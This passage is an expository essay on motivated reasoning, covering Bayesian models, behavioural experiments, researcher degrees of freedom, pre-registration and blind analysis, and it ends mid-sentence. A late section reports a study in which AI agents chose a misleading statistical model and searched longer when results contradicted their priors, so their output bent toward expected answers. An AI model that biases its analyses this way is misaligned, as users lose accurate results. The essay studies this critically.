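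Little and Nunnari (2025) argue in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that a wish affecting only the prior is nearly impossible to detect. They also consider it less harmful, since enough evidence will lead people with different wishes to similar beliefs. If the evidence puts the honest odds at 1 to 1,000, a wish that doubles them raises the buyer's confidence only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

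A more recent model, described in *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026), has a similar ambiguity. In this model, the mind first works out an honest probability unconsciously, then chooses what to believe by weighing the benefits of each belief, much as Pascal's wager recommends believing in God for the possible reward. Suppose an oil executive would get a value of 2 from accepting that the climate is changing, whether or not it is. Dismissing the idea would be worth 8 if it is false and 0 if it is true. If *p* is the honest probability that the climate is changing, dismissing the idea is worth 8 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the executive would dismiss it whenever *p* is below 75%.

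So the executive will deny climate change until the evidence makes it at least 75% likely. Someone with no stake, who believes whatever is more likely than not but starts with odds a third as high as the executive's, would change sides at the same point. Rigoli's model is a proposal about how the mind works, not a test of it. If it is right, the executive's mind contains an honest estimate, but the executive is conscious only of the belief that was selected.

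### Good news and bad news

Researchers can avoid some of the ambiguity by using evidence with a known likelihood ratio, which lets them calculate how much an honest person should change their beliefs. They can also look for mistakes that no prior could justify, such as wrong sums. Little and Nunnari cite work by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler in which people made basic addition errors when the errors led to more pleasant beliefs.

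In a common experiment, people take an intelligence test, estimate how well they did compared with others, and then get a hint that is right with a known probability. If they revise their estimates more after good news than after equally strong bad news, wishful thinking may have influenced them. David Eil and Justin Rao found this pattern in 2011, as did Markus Möbius and colleagues. But *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists five other papers that did not find it. Participants in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* (2018) usually revised their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires, to much the same extent after good and bad news. Thaler suspects that this general underreaction hides the smaller effects of motivated reasoning.

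The tendency to favour good news may also depend on the circumstances. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reviews an experiment by Christoph Drobner in which people favoured good news when they did not expect to learn the true answer soon, but treated good and bad news alike when they expected to learn it immediately. In another experiment reviewed in the paper, people thought wishfully about possible losses but not about possible gains.

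People can respond evenly to good and bad news and still be influenced by a wish. The wishful buyer in the table correctly triples her odds after good news and divides them by seven after bad news. These experiments can detect a wish that distorts how people respond to the news, but not one that had already raised their initial estimate.

### Whether skill makes the bias worse

Politically opposed Americans tend to disagree most about factual questions when they are well educated, good with numbers or scientifically literate. One explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at defending what they want to believe. In a 2013 experiment, Kahan had people take the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how inclined they are to think analytically, and told them that it measured open-mindedness. He told some that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do.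 People thought the test more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this difference was largest among those with the highest scores.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that changing which side a result favours also changes how well it fits what people already believe. Someone who has met many closed-minded climate sceptics has a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well. They also think researchers should measure what people believe afterwards, not only what they think of the evidence. For example, the coffee-drinking women who doubted Kunda's caffeine article still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

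In their first study, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements favoured each party. After each answer, a computer displayed "true" or "false", and participants knew it would be right two thirds of the time. Participants later rated the statements again. Someone who was 60% sure of a statement and saw "false" should have lowered their estimate to 43%, whatever their politics.

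In this study and a second one, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the right answer by Bayes' rule and showed little sign of being more biased toward their party. But a one-word signal leaves less room for clever excuses than a real argument, so reasoning skill might still make people more biased when they have an argument to criticize.

This idea is called *motivated numeracy* when it is applied to people who are good with numbers. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, cite six papers that support it, two that found no clear effect, and two in which numerate people were less biased. They tested the idea on 556 people in Britain, and again on 1,198. Each participant interpreted data from two invented studies of stricter rules on carbon emissions, one in which emissions fell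 under the rules and one in which they rose.

People tended to read the data in line with their opinion of such rules, and numerate people did so as strongly as others. But numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results. Misreading data to fit an opinion is better evidence of bias than giving an unwelcome study a low rating, because a reader who distrusts a study can still report its results correctly. It doesn't fully separate the effect of wishes from that of beliefs, since a reader might check a surprising table more carefully than an expected one without caring how it turns out.

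*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) describes a study in which the link between skill and partisan bias disappeared after researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the climate. More reflective people relied more on those beliefs, and doing so can be honest. But by Little's argument, this doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people's wishes may have shaped their prior beliefs.

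Overall, the evidence for motivated numeracy is weak. Skilled people on opposite sides disagree more than less skilled people do, but this may be because they also know more, trust different experts and have firmer priors.

### Messages that should change nothing

Thaler's experiment deals with differing priors by tailoring the evidence to each person. It works as follows:

1. A participant answers a factual question with a number, choosing one that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. This is the median of their beliefs.
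2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. One always tells the truth and the other always lies.
3. The source tells the participant that the true answer is above, or below, the number they gave.
4. The participant estimates how likely it is that the message came from the truthful source.

Suppose the message is "above". The truthful source sends it if the answer is above the participant's number, and the lying source sends it if the answer is below. The participant considers each 50% likely, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the participant should learn nothing from it about which source they have. The same goes for "below". Confirmation bias shouldn't matter either, because neither message fits the participant's existing belief better than the other.

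About 1,000 Americans took part. Nine topics were political, including crime under President Obama, racial discrimination in hiring, whether refugees increase violent crime, gun laws, and whether girls or boys are better at maths. Participants rated a message that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. People also tended to trust flattering messages about their own performance in the experiment. Thaler repeated the study a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

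People trusted messages on three neutral topics less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones. On the political topics, they trusted false messages that pushed them further from the right answer more than true ones that would have corrected them.

Participants may not have given their real medians. Someone who thinks the answer has a 54.5% chance of being above the number they gave should trust "above" at 54.5% and "below" at 45.5%. That 9-point gap requires no motivated reasoning, so a small but consistent error in the reported medians would be enough to explain the results. Thaler checked for this and concluded that it did not explain them.

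This experiment is some of the best evidence that wishes affect how people judge information, but it shows only that a wish changed their reaction to a new message. If a wish had already shifted someone's beliefs by a fixed multiplier, it would have shifted their median too. They would then have treated "above" and "below" messages alike, and the experiment would have classified them as honest.

### Giving people something to wish for

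Another approach is for the experimenter to create the wish to believe a particular conclusion. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to do this, but argues that earlier studies of politics did not do it cleanly. The next section describes an experiment by Little and Nunnari, who instead varied whether people learned what they might want to believe before or after the other information.

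Qiao's study, published in September 2026, used balls and urns instead of politics. A computer chose between two urns, X and Y, with known probabilities. It also chose one of two carts, which determined the mix of purple and orange balls in each urn. Participants saw one ball and said how likely it was that it came from urn X. In one condition they got the same payment whichever urn the computer had chosen, and in the other they got more if it was X. Their guesses couldn't affect which urn it was, but the higher payment for X gave them a reason to hope for it.

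Qiao set the prior and gave the same people the same problems with and without a reason to hope, so this design can detect a wish even if it acts as a fixed multiplier. On average, the extra payment raised people's confidence in urn X by only 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 8.4 points among participants who seemed to pick whichever cart best explained the ball and ignore the other, and 0.5 points among those who took both carts into account, as Bayes' rule requires.

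A wish can more easily influence reasoning when there is a single favoured explanation. To see why, suppose each urn and each cart is equally likely, and the ball is purple.

| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Cart B | 40% | 80% | 60% |

A person who uses both carts should be 52% confident in urn X. A person who uses only the cart that better explains the ball will choose cart B, which makes a purple ball more likely, and will be 33% confident in X. Suppose hoping for X makes both people overcount X's purple balls by a factor of 1.3. The first person's confidence rises to 59%. To the second person, cart A now seems to explain the ball slightly better than cart B, so she switches to it and her confidence jumps to 78%.

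About 17% of Qiao's participants seemed to reason from one cart in the main analysis, and about a third did in another. People care much less about a small payment for a coloured ball than about their politics or their home, so the effect probably isn't the same size in those cases. But the buyer who considers only one explanation for the damp at a time could make the same kind of jump.

### Looking at one's own beliefs

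The house buyer might try to check her reasoning by asking how she reacted to the surveyor. She finds that the joint in the gutter tripled her odds, as it should have, and that she would have given up the gutter explanation if the patch had been elsewhere. She is now 86% confident. All of this would be true whether she had seen water pouring over the gutter or had seen nothing and doubled the odds because of her wish.

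If she had become surer after hearing that the patch was nowhere near the gutter, she would have good reason to suspect herself. But reacting sensibly to the evidence wouldn't show that she had reasoned honestly, and neither would her final belief. She would also need to know why she started at 2 to 1. If she doesn't remember the water, she could ask what odds she would have given for the same damp patch in a house she didn't want.

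## Experiments on knowing the wanted answer before seeing the evidence

The house buyer can only guess what odds she would have given for the same damp patch in a house she didn't want. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by controlling when people learn which answer they want. Suppose an estate agent sends the buyer a survey with the address blacked out. She judges how likely the wall is to be sound, then learns that the survey describes the house she loves. Another buyer, who loves the house just as much, makes the same judgment from the same survey with the address showing. If buyers who see the address first are regularly more confident that the wall is sound, their wish has probably affected how they read the survey.

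### Why the order should not matter

An *order effect* is a difference in final belief caused only by the order in which the same information arrives. Bayes' rule produces no order effects, because multiplying odds by likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order. If the joint in the gutter has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a separate finding has a ratio of 2, the buyer's odds go from 1:1 to 6:1 whichever she hears about first.

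Little and Nunnari point out that this holds even when one fact changes the meaning of another. Suppose a builder says a wall is sound. There is a 50% chance that he inspected it, in which case he is certainly right. Otherwise he is guessing. A buyer who gave the wall a 50% chance of being sound should go to 75% when she hears his opinion. If she then learns that he inspected the wall, she should go to 100%, and if she learns that he was guessing, she should return to 50%. She would have reached the same figure if she had known from the start whether he inspected it.

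To test whether wanting a particular answer affects how people judge evidence, researchers give them a reason to want one, such as a commission or a side in a lawsuit. They vary whether people learn about it before or after they see the evidence.

Little and Nunnari describe how a wish could produce an order effect. In their model, information has its full effect on people who take it in and none on people who ignore it. People who know which answer they want are more likely to ignore unwelcome information. People who find out after seeing the information can't easily ignore what they have already taken in or recover what they missed. Suppose a finding should lower a buyer's confidence in the wall from 50% to 25%. If 40% of buyers ignore it when they know which house it concerns, their average confidence will be 35%. If only 10% ignore it when they don't know, the average will be 27.5%, and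 it will stay there when they learn the address.

The test can miss a wish that only raises someone's initial estimate of how likely the conclusion is, so people may have started out too hopeful even if researchers find no order effect.

### Litigants and advisers

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used this design in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) to study why people fail to settle lawsuits. Going to court is expensive, so both sides should have good reason to settle. The researchers cite a study of asbestos cases in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

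Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had the same material, and that a judge in Texas had used it to decide on an award. Before negotiating, they judged what a fair settlement would be and predicted the judge's decision. Both sides were trying to predict the same number, so different ideas of fairness can't explain a disagreement between their predictions.

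Pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that people who know which side they are on interpret the facts in its favour, and then reject offers that the other side considers reasonable. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review further experiments in which reducing this bias also reduced the number of failed negotiations. Still, a failed negotiation is only indirect evidence of a distorted belief, because someone who has spent longer thinking of himself as the motorcyclist may also bargain harder.

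Uri Gneezy and colleagues applied the design to financial advice instead of lawsuits in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers judged investments for a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. The commission influenced their advice more if they learned about it before judging the investments rather than afterwards.

### Choosing what to see first

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) investigated whether people expect their advice to be more selfish if they learn about a commission before seeing the evidence, and whether they would rather prevent this or take advantage of it. The 9,323 participants acted as advisers, each recommending product A or product B to a client who had no other information. Each product was an urn of five balls, and the client would get the amount shown on a ball drawn from the urn they chose.

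| Urn | $2 balls | $0 balls | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | $1.20 |
| B, if its quality is high | 4 | 1 | $1.60 |
| B, if its quality is low | 2 | 3 | $0.80 |

B was equally likely to be of high or low quality, so the two products were worth the same on average at the start. The adviser then saw one ball from B. A $0 ball is three times as likely to come from the low-quality urn, so it should raise the probability of low quality from 50% to 75%. That lowers B's average payment to $1.00 and makes A the better choice for the client. A $2 ball is twice as likely to come from the high-quality urn, which raises B's average payment to about $1.33 and makes B the better choice.

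The adviser also earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product. In most cases the ball favoured the other product.

In an initial experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly assigned advisers to learn about their commission either before or after seeing the ball. When the ball and the commission favoured different products, 79% of advisers who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. When both favoured the same product, the figures were 89% and 86%.

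All the advisers saw the commission on the screen where they made their recommendation, so both groups knew what selfish advice would earn them. Another group saw the ball and the commission at the same time, and behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. Judging the ball before knowing what one wants it to show apparently helps.

In the main experiment, other advisers could choose the order. When the choice was free, 55% of a general online sample asked to see the commission first, as did 45% of people who said they worked in finance or law. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia made some advisers pay 5 cents, a third of the commission, if they wanted one of the orders. 41% paid when the charge was for seeing the commission first, and 30% paid when it was for seeing the ball first.

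Seeing the commission early had no direct effect on what anyone earned, so a purely selfish adviser could have kept the 5 cents, waited for the final screen and recommended whichever product paid the commission. Some advisers who paid to see it early may have been curious, but others seem to have expected that this would make it easier to give selfish advice.

An experiment in which third parties chose the order for an adviser supports this. They saw neither the ball nor the commission, so curiosity gave them no reason to prefer either order. When they earned money if the adviser gave selfish advice, 58% chose to show the commission first, compared with 44% when they earned money if the adviser gave good advice. Some people therefore foresee the effect, though the 14-point difference suggests that many don't.

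Among advisers who explained their choice, 41% of the general sample and 53% of the professionals who asked for the ball first said they did so partly to limit bias, compared with 5% and 7% of those who asked for the commission first. In a later task, 55% of those who had asked for the ball first chose not to learn about a new commission until they had given their advice, compared with about 31% of the others.

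### The gap of 19 to 20 points

The computer gave advisers the order they had asked for with 75% probability. When they got it and faced a conflict, those who had asked for the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to give selfish advice than those who had asked for the ball first. When advisers got the opposite order, there was no gap.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also compared advisers who had made the same choice but got different orders. These comparisons suggest a simpler explanation than that the order affects only people who get the one they wanted. The table combines their estimates to show roughly how much more often each group gave selfish advice than the least selfish group.

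| | Saw the ball first | Saw the commission first |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the ball first | 0 points | 9 points |
| Asked for the commission first | 10 points | 20 points |

Seeing the commission first makes advisers about 10 points more selfish, whichever order they asked for. Advisers who asked to see it first are also about 10 points more selfish, whichever order they got. The two differences add up to about 20 points when everyone gets their choice, but cancel out when nobody does, because the more selfish advisers then see the ball first.

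The philosopher Alfred Mele and others have asked whether people can deliberately deceive themselves, since knowing about the plan might spoil it. In the bottom row, advisers who asked to see the commission first still gave selfish advice about 10 percentage points more often when they were shown it first than when they weren't, so planning for the effect didn't prevent it.

But an adviser may know which product is better and still recommend the other, so selfish advice doesn't prove self-deception. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia therefore asked advisers, after they had made their recommendations, how likely it was that B was of low quality. They measured how much the answers responded to the ball, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following Bayes' rule. Among advisers who had got the order they wanted, the average response was 0.31 when the ball conflicted with the commission and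 0.38 when it agreed. After a $0 ball, Bayes' rule gives a 75% chance that B is of low quality, while those responses would give about 58% and 60%.

Advisers who asked to see the commission first, and did, responded less to the ball than those who asked to see the ball first, and did. Their response was weaker both when the ball was unwelcome (0.27 against 0.35) and when it was welcome (0.32 against 0.44). A wish to recommend the product that paid the commission should have weakened only their response to the unwelcome ball. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call their evidence that advisers suppressed unwelcome balls suggestive but weak. So although the order clearly changed what advisers recommended, it is much less clear that their beliefs changed because of what they wanted to recommend.

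### Endorsements and assigned arguments

Little and Nunnari measured people's opinions directly and used real political information. They asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans to consider six proposals from recent state ballots, including one that would have introduced ranked-choice voting for several offices in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully make it look Democratic or Republican by choosing which politicians to mention. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the politicians' names.

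Several results looked like partisan bias. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it than when the positions were reversed. Reading a favourable argument instead of a hostile one made a difference of only 5.5 points. People also rated an argument about 10 points higher, out of 100, when it agreed with what they already thought.

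An honest person who trusts their own judgement and their party's could do all of this. If knowing the party's position had distorted how people read the argument, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first. It mattered 0.8 points less, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error ruled out an increase of much more than 1 point. People were also no better at remembering arguments that suited their party's position.

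This is good evidence against partisan bias in reading about these proposals. It may not apply to issues people feel more strongly about, such as abortion. Little and Nunnari needed proposals that weren't strongly associated with a party, because nobody would believe a randomly assigned party position on abortion.

In their second experiment, another 1,500 people each considered three of the proposals, this time without seeing any endorsements. The researchers randomly assigned them to write an argument for or against each proposal, with a possible bonus if it was persuasive. Everyone read four short pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. After writing their arguments, they said how likely they would be to vote for each proposal.

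People who argued for a proposal ended up more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12 percentage points among those who learned their side before reading, and about 7 among those who learned it after.

The 7 points can't come from biased reading, because these participants had finished reading when they learned their side. Perhaps writing an argument made them think of new reasons for that side, and they counted those reasons without allowing for not having looked for any on the other. Or perhaps they wanted to seem consistent with what they had just written.

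The order effect is the additional 4.7 points. An effect about half as large also appeared when participants estimated how many other people would support the proposal. They could earn money for accurate estimates, so a wish to seem consistent probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

Little and Nunnari also asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. People who knew they would be arguing for a proposal became more favourable to it as they read, compared with others who saw the same mix of information. This gradual change accounts for about half of the order effect. People who knew their side in advance were also more likely to use supporting information in their arguments. The researchers devised both checks after the experiment, so the results are less convincing than those of a planned test. In the planned memory test, people were only slightly better at remembering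 information that supported their side, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that arguing about politics produces more motivated reasoning than belonging to a party does. If they are right, politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

### Attention, memory and having a case to make

An order effect means that something besides the evidence influenced people's answers, but not necessarily a wish. The cause could be memory, since people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the endorsement or the assigned side at the beginning or the end.

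Knowing what a text is about helps people remember it. In a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, people read vague sentences about arranging things into groups. They were more likely to recall the sentences if they knew beforehand that the subject was doing laundry. Someone who knows that she must argue for ranked-choice voting can likewise see how each fact could help her case. Concentrating on the useful facts is a sensible way to prepare an argument, even if she doesn't care whether the proposal is any good. But she makes a mistake if she then gives her own opinion as if she had read everything with equal care.

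Attention might also explain much of what the advisers did. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's model assumes that people pay more attention to whatever they see first. An adviser who sees the commission first may take in less information from the ball, which would explain the weaker response to welcome balls. An adviser who has barely noticed the ball thinks the two products are about equally good, so has no reason to turn down the 15 cents. In the model, selfish advisers also suppress the unwelcome balls they did notice, but attention alone would make the advice more selfish.

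Little and Nunnari's two experiments together give one reason to doubt that attention explains everything. If people simply gave more weight to whatever came first, party endorsements should have had an order effect too. People's reasons for wanting an answer seem to matter, or at least whether they have a case to make. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the second experiment also read more information and had to write something.

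Pace and colleagues (2025) found no similar order effect in an experiment that ended with a consumption choice. Little and Nunnari mention this as an exception to the usual finding and think the setting may matter. Consumers, unlike litigants, advisers and debaters, don't have to persuade anyone else. The house buyer may therefore be less likely to reason toward the answer she wants while she reads the survey alone than when she starts planning what to tell her sister.

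Having to persuade someone may not be necessary, though. In a balls-and-urns experiment by Je and Youn (2024), people who stood to earn more from one colour formed different beliefs depending on whether they learned that a signal was informative before or after seeing it. This happened only when they started from certain probabilities.

### Analysts with the same data

Researchers who analyse data have far more freedom than someone reading four pieces of information, because they decide which cases to include, what to adjust for and when to stop. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined an experiment in which many teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. The researchers had already stated their views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured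 immigration tended to estimate more positive effects, and teams that opposed it tended to estimate more negative ones. They got different answers by choosing different statistical models. Other researchers in the experiment gave lower marks to the methods of the teams with the strongest views, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to honest disagreement between experts.

But nobody assigned the researchers their views at random, so those who favour immigration may also have had different training, or honest reasons to expect a different answer. A more informative experiment would have the same analyst study the same numbers twice, under labels that suggest different answers. A person would probably recognise the numbers the second time, but a computer program that starts afresh each time would have no memory of them.

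Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran this label-swap experiment with four AI agents, which are language models that can write and run their own analyses. In the medical part, the agents analysed 20,000 invented patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. When asked beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as the more likely cause. The exposure was harmful in these data, and a model that adjusted for differences between patients before the exposure showed this. Adjusting for later clinic visits and medication, which the exposure could have affected, hid some or all of the harm. Yang also made a reversed version, in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. Yang recorded every step, including how many commands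 each agent ran after first fitting the correct model and which model it finally chose. Each cell below gives the figure for alcohol first and vaccination second.

| Agent | Further commands (harmful exposure) | Chose the misleading model (harmful exposure) | Further commands (harmless exposure) | Chose the misleading model (harmless exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 6% / 66% | 1.7 / 1.5 | 0% / 0% |
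| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 / 19.2 | 0% / 8% | 17.6 / 14.2 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 / 4.2 | 40% / 72% | 3.7 / 3.2 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 / 5.2 | 0% / 0% | 4.8 / 5.1 | 0% / 0% |

When the exposure was harmful, all four agents ran more commands under the vaccination label, and three of them chose the misleading model more often. When it was harmless, three agents ran more commands under the alcohol label, though two of them only barely, and Gemini and GLM chose the misleading model only under that label. The reversal matters because an agent that merely thought vaccine studies needed a different adjustment would have made it in both versions of the data. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, since it never chose the misleading model and its searches were about equally long under both labels. GLM originally found the harm in only 12% of its vaccination runs, but this rose to 46% when Yang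 clarified the instructions by specifying which effect to estimate and pointing out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. It found the harm in every alcohol run.

### When a surprising result deserves a second look

Yang calls this pattern motivated reasoning, by which Yang means protecting a prior belief. But nothing in the experiment gave the agents a reason to want vaccines to be safe or alcohol to be dangerous. The pattern is therefore closer to confirmation bias, and some of it may not be bias.

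An honest analyst would also search longer for mistakes after a surprising result. Suppose she is 95% sure that a vaccine is harmless, and that any analysis she runs has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that reverses its answer. If the analysis finds no harm, the chance of such a mistake is less than 1%. If it finds harm, the chance is 68%. She therefore has good reason to check the code again if she finds harm, and almost none if she doesn't.

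Asking what would end her search is more revealing. If she is looking for mistakes, she should stop once she has checked the likely places, even if the result still surprises her. If she stops as soon as some model gives the answer she expected, she is acting like the buyer who rings builders until one says the wall is sound.

Her choice of model is harder to judge. If she doesn't know whether to adjust for later clinic visits, an implausible answer is some evidence against the model that produced it. She could reasonably lean toward one model for alcohol and the other for vaccination, and swap them when the data are reversed, much as some of Yang's agents did. So switching models doesn't by itself prove that an analyst is protecting a belief. But the agents had less reason to be uncertain. The original records described the visits and medication as measured during follow-up, so the agents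 could have worked out which model was correct without looking at the results.

Even an honest analyst should tell her readers if she chose her model based on her expectations. Otherwise, a reader who also starts out 95% sure that the vaccine is harmless may take her result as independent support and count the same expectation twice.

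## Pre-registration and blind analysis

If an analyst chooses her model because she likes its answer, the answer is poor evidence for anyone else. She can avoid this through *pre-registration*, which means recording her hypothesis and planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the data. She can also use *blind analysis*, which means choosing the model while someone hides the result from her, or the labels that would reveal it. Medical researchers and psychologists mostly use pre-registration, and physicists often use blind analysis.

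### How a result can select its own method

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. A *false positive* is a significant result when there is no real effect. If a researcher runs five independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of no false positives is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance of at least one is 23%. With twenty tests, as in the example of the 20 fruits, the chance of at least one is 64%.

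One experiment can offer many tests, because researchers have many choices about how to collect and analyse the data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology*. They checked how about 30 psychology articles dealt with reaction times that seemed too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so someone who hopes for a significant result can pick a rule that gives one and sincerely believe it is the best.

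To see how much flexibility in analysis matters, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect and analysed each set as a flexible researcher might. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people.

| What the researcher is free to do | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
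| Adjust for gender, or look for a different effect in men and women | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

This freedom makes a significant result much weaker evidence. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and should raise a reader's confidence that the effect is real from 50% to 94%. If the researcher used all four freedoms, the chance of a false positive is 60.7%, so the ratio can't be more than 1/0.607, or about 1.6, and the reader's confidence should rise to 62% at most.

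Stopping data collection when a result is significant, and continuing when it isn't, is enough to raise the rate of false positives. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at their results. Suppose a researcher starts with 10 people in each group, tests again each time she adds one more person to each group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 people per group. If there is no real effect, she will still find a significant one 22% of the time.

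"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) describes a real experiment run to "show" that a song can make people younger. The researchers first reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth. The difference was statistically significant after they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers. All of this was true, but the researchers had left out that they tested 34 students with three songs, asked about many other things, including how old the students felt, and checked the results after every 10 or so participants. Without the adjustment, the difference was smaller and nowhere near significant.

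### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if she would have run a different one on different data.

Gelman and Loken's "The Garden of Forking Paths" describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care or about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain it by saying that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, she runs the test that seems natural given the data she sees.

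Suppose there is no real effect in either men or women, and a researcher tests only the sex that shows the more striking difference. She runs one test, but it will be significant whenever a test of either sex would have been. At a 5% significance threshold, her chance of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better result.

A conclusion should change when the data change. But if analysts choose their method after seeing the data, the method can change too, and different data can lead to the same conclusion.

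Gelman and Loken found signs of this in two papers published in the same journal in 2013. One reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink when they were most fertile, and the other that fertility affected how women planned to vote. The first compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while the second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. The first reported an effect across all women, and the second reported opposite effects in single and married women. Gelman and Loken accept that the first paper's researchers weren't hunting for significance. They regret having called such work "fishing", partly because researchers who know they didn't fish may wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

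Psychologists call it *p-hacking* when a researcher makes choices that depend on the data, often to get a significant result. *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. If the maths researcher finds the pattern only in men and then writes an introduction predicting it in men, her readers will think she predicted the pattern when she fitted her hypothesis to it. She can form a hypothesis from the data, but she is wrong to hide that she did, because readers then can't allow for the others she might have formed.

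Simmons and colleagues proposed a remedy based mainly on disclosure. Researchers would choose their stopping rule in advance, then report every measure, every condition, and the results with and without exclusions and adjustments. They rejected demanding stronger results from researchers who make more choices, because nobody can count those choices reliably. They also thought switching to Bayesian statistics would add more choices, such as which prior to use.

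### What a pre-registration contains

Templates vary between fields. Those described in *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* ask for hypotheses, predictions, groups, controls, sample size and the method of randomisation. A thorough pre-registration works roughly like this:

1. The researchers write down each hypothesis and the result it predicts, including the direction of any difference.
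2. They describe the participants, the groups and the measures, and say which measure is the main one.
3. They set the sample size, or a rule for stopping.
4. They specify the statistical test, the adjustments, the grounds for excluding data and the result that would count as support.
5. They deposit the plan in a public registry, which records the date.
6. They collect the data, carry out the plan and report the outcome. They can run other analyses too, but label them as exploratory.

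Most psychology registries don't check whether a plan is specific enough to rule anything out. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a stricter one at the University of Edinburgh, which has registered studies of alleged psychic abilities since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a hypothesis-testing study and have asked for changes to nearly all of them. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

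In a *registered report*, a journal decides whether to publish a study before the results exist. Reviewers read the introduction, methods and planned analysis, and can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After that, any changes must be minor and need an editor's approval. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version from 1976 to 1992.

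A registered report also addresses publication bias, which ordinary pre-registration does not. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up negative ones. If twenty teams each register and honestly test an effect that doesn't exist, about one will get a significant result, and that team's paper may be the only one readers see.

### How physicists blind an analysis

An estate agent who blacks out the address on a survey before sending it is using a simple form of blinding. The American physicist Frank Dunnington also used blinding in the 1930s, when he measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between two parts of the apparatus. He had a machinist set the angle near 340 degrees and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the analysis, so until then nobody could tell whether the result agreed with earlier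 ones.

A common modern method is to add a secret number to the result. Suppose a team is measuring a quantity that earlier experiments put at 9.0:

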